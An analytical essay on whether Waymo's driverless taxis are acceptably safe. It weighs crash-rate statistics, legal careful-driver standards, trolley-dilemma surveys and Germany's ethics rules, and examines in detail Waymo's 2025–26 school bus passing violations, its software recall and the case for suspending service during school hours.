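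People in rear-end crashes gain least from driverless cars. Jang found that, in the more severe of these crashes across all US operators, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. Some of the drivers behind were probably following too closely. Sudden braking by driverless cars could also cause such crashes, though Jang saw no sign of this.

Good averages may also hide conditions in which the cars do worse. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024) found that automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most matched situations but, according to Jang, about five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk. The study included cars with driver assistance as well as driverless ones, so it is weak evidence about Waymo.

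Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately. At the recent US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, too few for a reliable comparison. The figures also leave out freeways and any crash the car may have helped cause without touching anyone. Few operators publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate these rates for most of Waymo's rivals.

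The total number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that, across all US operators, incidents causing injury or damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But the cars drove 3.3 times as far, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. The roads still became safer if those extra miles replaced human driving, but may not have if they replaced walking or bus trips.

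Waymo is physically safer than the average driver for every type of road user it reports on. There is no comparable measurement for emergency crews, residents or drivers for hire. A verdict on Waymo also doesn't apply to other companies.

### The driver a robot has to match

A taxi driver may take a fare from a rival or briefly block the lane while a passenger gets in, but he may not run a red light because the passenger is late. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a legal standard for self-driving vehicles in a similar role. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must also write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall.

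In June 2025 the British government said it would allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Before permitting a pilot, the authorities must consult the emergency services likely to be affected, so fire crews can raise concerns that don't show up in crash statistics.

The international rules use nearly the same standard. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, forbids the system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The test is whether a competent and careful driver could have avoided the collision. In January 2026 a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe approved a draft global regulation on automated driving in general and sent it on for a vote due that June. The draft would require manufacturers to document their argument that the system is safe, submit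 to audits, and keep reporting on the system's performance once it is in use.

This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison with average drivers, who include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers, since nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. But Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes is 18 per cent of the average, so it would fall short only if the rate for careful drivers were lower still. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. The study had not been peer-reviewed when Waymo cited it. Drivers of recent models do better than average, though they aren't all careful.

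Careful driving means slowing down where a child might run out, as well as braking quickly when one does. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a girl who ran into the road near her primary school in Santa Monica, and she suffered minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that, by the company's model, a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14. An impact at 14 has more than five times the energy of one at 6. But the model starts with the car already doing 17. A careful driver passing a line of stopped cars outside a school as pupils arrived might have been doing 10. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious for the place and time of day.

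Waymo probably meets the careful-and-competent standard for driving in general. Whether it does so around schools is still open.

### Passengers against pedestrians

Suppose a car can't stop in time and must either hit ten pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan put cases like this to Americans in six online surveys. In one, 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger than to kill the ten. When the swerve would save only one pedestrian, 23 per cent approved.

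The respondents were much less keen to own such a car. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and a family member at 19 on average, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them. The average likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 if the government required such cars to minimise deaths, and 59 if it did not.

A requirement to sacrifice passengers could therefore lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region, and self-driving cars prevent 80 per cent of the deaths on whatever share of the driving they take over. If they protect their passengers and take over half the driving, 60 people die. If the law makes them minimise deaths, they might prevent 81 per cent, but if they take over only a fifth of the driving, about 84 people die. This assumes that people would act as they said they would in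 the survey. The argument also applies better to private cars than to taxis, since people hire a taxi for a short trip and rarely ask how it is programmed.

Later work supports the first half of the finding more firmly than the second. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from around the world and again found a strong preference for saving the larger number. But Rose Martin, Petko Kusev and Paul van Schaik reported in 2021 that people were more willing to buy the self-sacrificing car when they had considered the crash as pedestrians as well as passengers. The Moral Machine also made people choose between victims of different ages and sexes. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people answer that the car should treat everyone alike, most chose that answer.

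Critics doubt that any of this matters much on the road. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue that such dilemmas are very rare, and that a car would seldom recognise one or have enough control left to carry out its choice. The Santa Monica crash fits this description, since braking was the only useful thing the car could do.

Ordinary driving does create conflicts between the same parties, though, over small risks. Suppose that when a car overtakes a cyclist, leaving an extra half metre lowers the cyclist's risk of injury by 3 in a million but raises the passenger's by 1 in a million, because the car is closer to oncoming traffic. Over ten million overtakings, the wider gap would prevent 30 injuries to cyclists and cause 10 to passengers. Whoever sets the gap therefore affects how many cyclists and passengers are injured, even though no single journey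 contains a dilemma.

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving that deal with both kinds of case. Under these rules, the state should license automated driving systems only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. In an unavoidable accident, the car must put human life before animals and property, and it may not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition. The commission also forbade trading off one victim against another, but it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justified. People who take part in creating the risk may not sacrifice those who don't. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted the priority for human life and the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics.

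Under these rules, a car may not swerve onto the pavement and kill one person to save its three passengers, because the passengers chose to travel by car and the person on the pavement didn't. The rules are less clear about the cyclist, who is also using the road. General programming to leave the wider gap seems permissible, since it prevents three injuries for each one it causes and doesn't single out anyone in advance. A careful driver would be expected to do the same. So Waymo may not favour its passengers merely because they pay. Its figures for pedestrians and cyclists give no sign that it does, but they don't show what its software would do in a true dilemma.

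### The stopped school buses

American drivers must generally wait for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove round the front of it, near pupils getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were supposed to wait for stopped school buses, but also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars then treated waiting as holding up the bus and drove on, so a rule meant to help the bus overrode the one that protected the children getting off it.

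By 17 November Waymo had installed a correction in all 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Since the cars hit nobody, the failure didn't affect the crash figures, and limits like HSE's on the yearly risk of death wouldn't have revealed it. As in Kierans and colleagues' simulated case, an average over many kinds of event was a poor measure of the one that mattered most to pedestrians.

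Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while pupils were travelling, and Topka, an NHTSA official, wrote to the company on 24 November to ask whether it had complied. Waymo declined to suspend the service because it believed its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the violations continued, and by late January the district had documented 23.

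One of these, on the morning of 12 January in Austin, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

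Waymo's defenders can cite those five cars in its favour. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) says that Austin reported thousands of such violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. If replacing those drivers with Waymos would reduce violations, removing the Waymos could leave the children less safe.

The cars' good record at junctions and with pedestrians is a reason not to ban them, but it doesn't excuse their passing school buses. Waymo could have removed that fault without harming the record. Waymo had also put the fault into every car, so it could endanger children at many more stops than one careless driver would.

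Waymo has handled other dangers more cautiously. In 2026 it recalled its software twice, once because cars might drive into floodwater and once because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy for the first problem, and it restricted freeway driving because of the second. In December 2025 Waymo could argue that the school bus problem was different because it had already installed a remedy. That argument had failed by late January, because the violations had continued for two months.

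The fault was tolerable as long as Waymo couldn't reasonably have known of it. Monitoring caught it, and the company updated the software within about eight weeks of the first known case. But once it was clear that the update hadn't worked, it was not tolerable for the cars to keep driving past bus stops at school hours. A child could have been killed, and a few hours' restriction would have limited that risk.

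### Where a utilitarian and a contractualist part

Both would want the software corrected, since that takes little effort and deprives no one else of anything. They could disagree about what should happen in the weeks before the correction works.

Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, against 3.25 for human drivers. If a halt during school hours shifted 50,000 miles a week to human drivers, it would cause about one extra injury crash every seven weeks. The 23 violations occurred over about 20 school weeks, or roughly eight every seven weeks. A utilitarian who counts all injuries alike would therefore oppose the halt unless at least one violation in eight injured somebody. If she counted a child's injury as ten times as bad as an average one, the threshold would be about one in 80. None of the violations in Waymo's recall report led to a collision, so she might well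 let the cars keep running.

A contractualist would compare individuals instead. A rider who has to find another taxi for a five-mile trip faces an additional risk of about 1 in 70,000 of being in an injury crash, and may wait longer. A child who steps out from behind a bus as a car drives past could die, and she has no other protection. A contractualist who judged by what could happen to each of them that morning would find the child's complaint much stronger and require the halt, however many riders it inconvenienced. One who judged by their prospects over a whole school year would be less sure, because any given pupil was very unlikely to be at the bus that a Waymo passed, and the cars make her other walks safer.

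Utilitarians and contractualists could also disagree about the taxi drivers. A utilitarian would weigh the drivers' lost income against 55 fewer serious crashes and everyone's cheaper or easier journeys, and would probably accept the loss. A contractualist's answer again depends on whether to judge people's complaints by their prospects or by the results. If ten million people share these streets, 55 fewer serious crashes improve each person's prospects by lowering their risk by about 1 in 180,000, which looks small beside the loss of a livelihood. Judged by results, though, at least 55 people escaped death or serious injury, and any of them would have had a stronger complaint than a driver who must find other work. Either way, the drivers have a good case for help with the change, which a levy on fares could pay for. It would be hard to justify keeping the more dangerous cars to preserve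 their jobs.

### Who drew the line, and what they still need to know

Waymo decided when to release the software, when the fix was good enough and whether to keep driving during school hours. The people best placed to speak for the children could only make requests. A 2017 Texas law bars cities and other local bodies from regulating automated vehicles. A 2025 law lets a state agency authorise and suspend driverless services, but neither law gives school districts any power. It would have been fairer if violations documented by the district had triggered a temporary halt during school hours, which Waymo could lift by showing an independent reviewer that its fix worked.

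NHTSA has the authority to question the remedy, but it did so late. In November 2026 it opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had come after the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

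On this evidence the service may continue, with a restriction around school buses ready to take effect if the violations return. The fact most likely to change that verdict is how often a Waymo meets a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for this number in December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*). Without it, nobody can compare Waymo with human drivers. If its cars in Austin met 200 stopped buses a week, 23 violations in 20 weeks would be about one in every 170 encounters. If they met 2,000 a week, the rate would be about one in 1,700.

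The same number would show how strong the evidence is from the months without a citation since March. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. If that means 3,000, and there were 22 school weeks between March and November, the cars met about 66,000 stopped buses. If they passed none of them illegally, the true rate would very probably be below one in 22,000, and the restriction could stay in reserve. But Waymo spoke only of citations, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. If the buses' own cameras showed even one violation a week during those months, the cars should stay away from school buses until Waymo can show why they happened.
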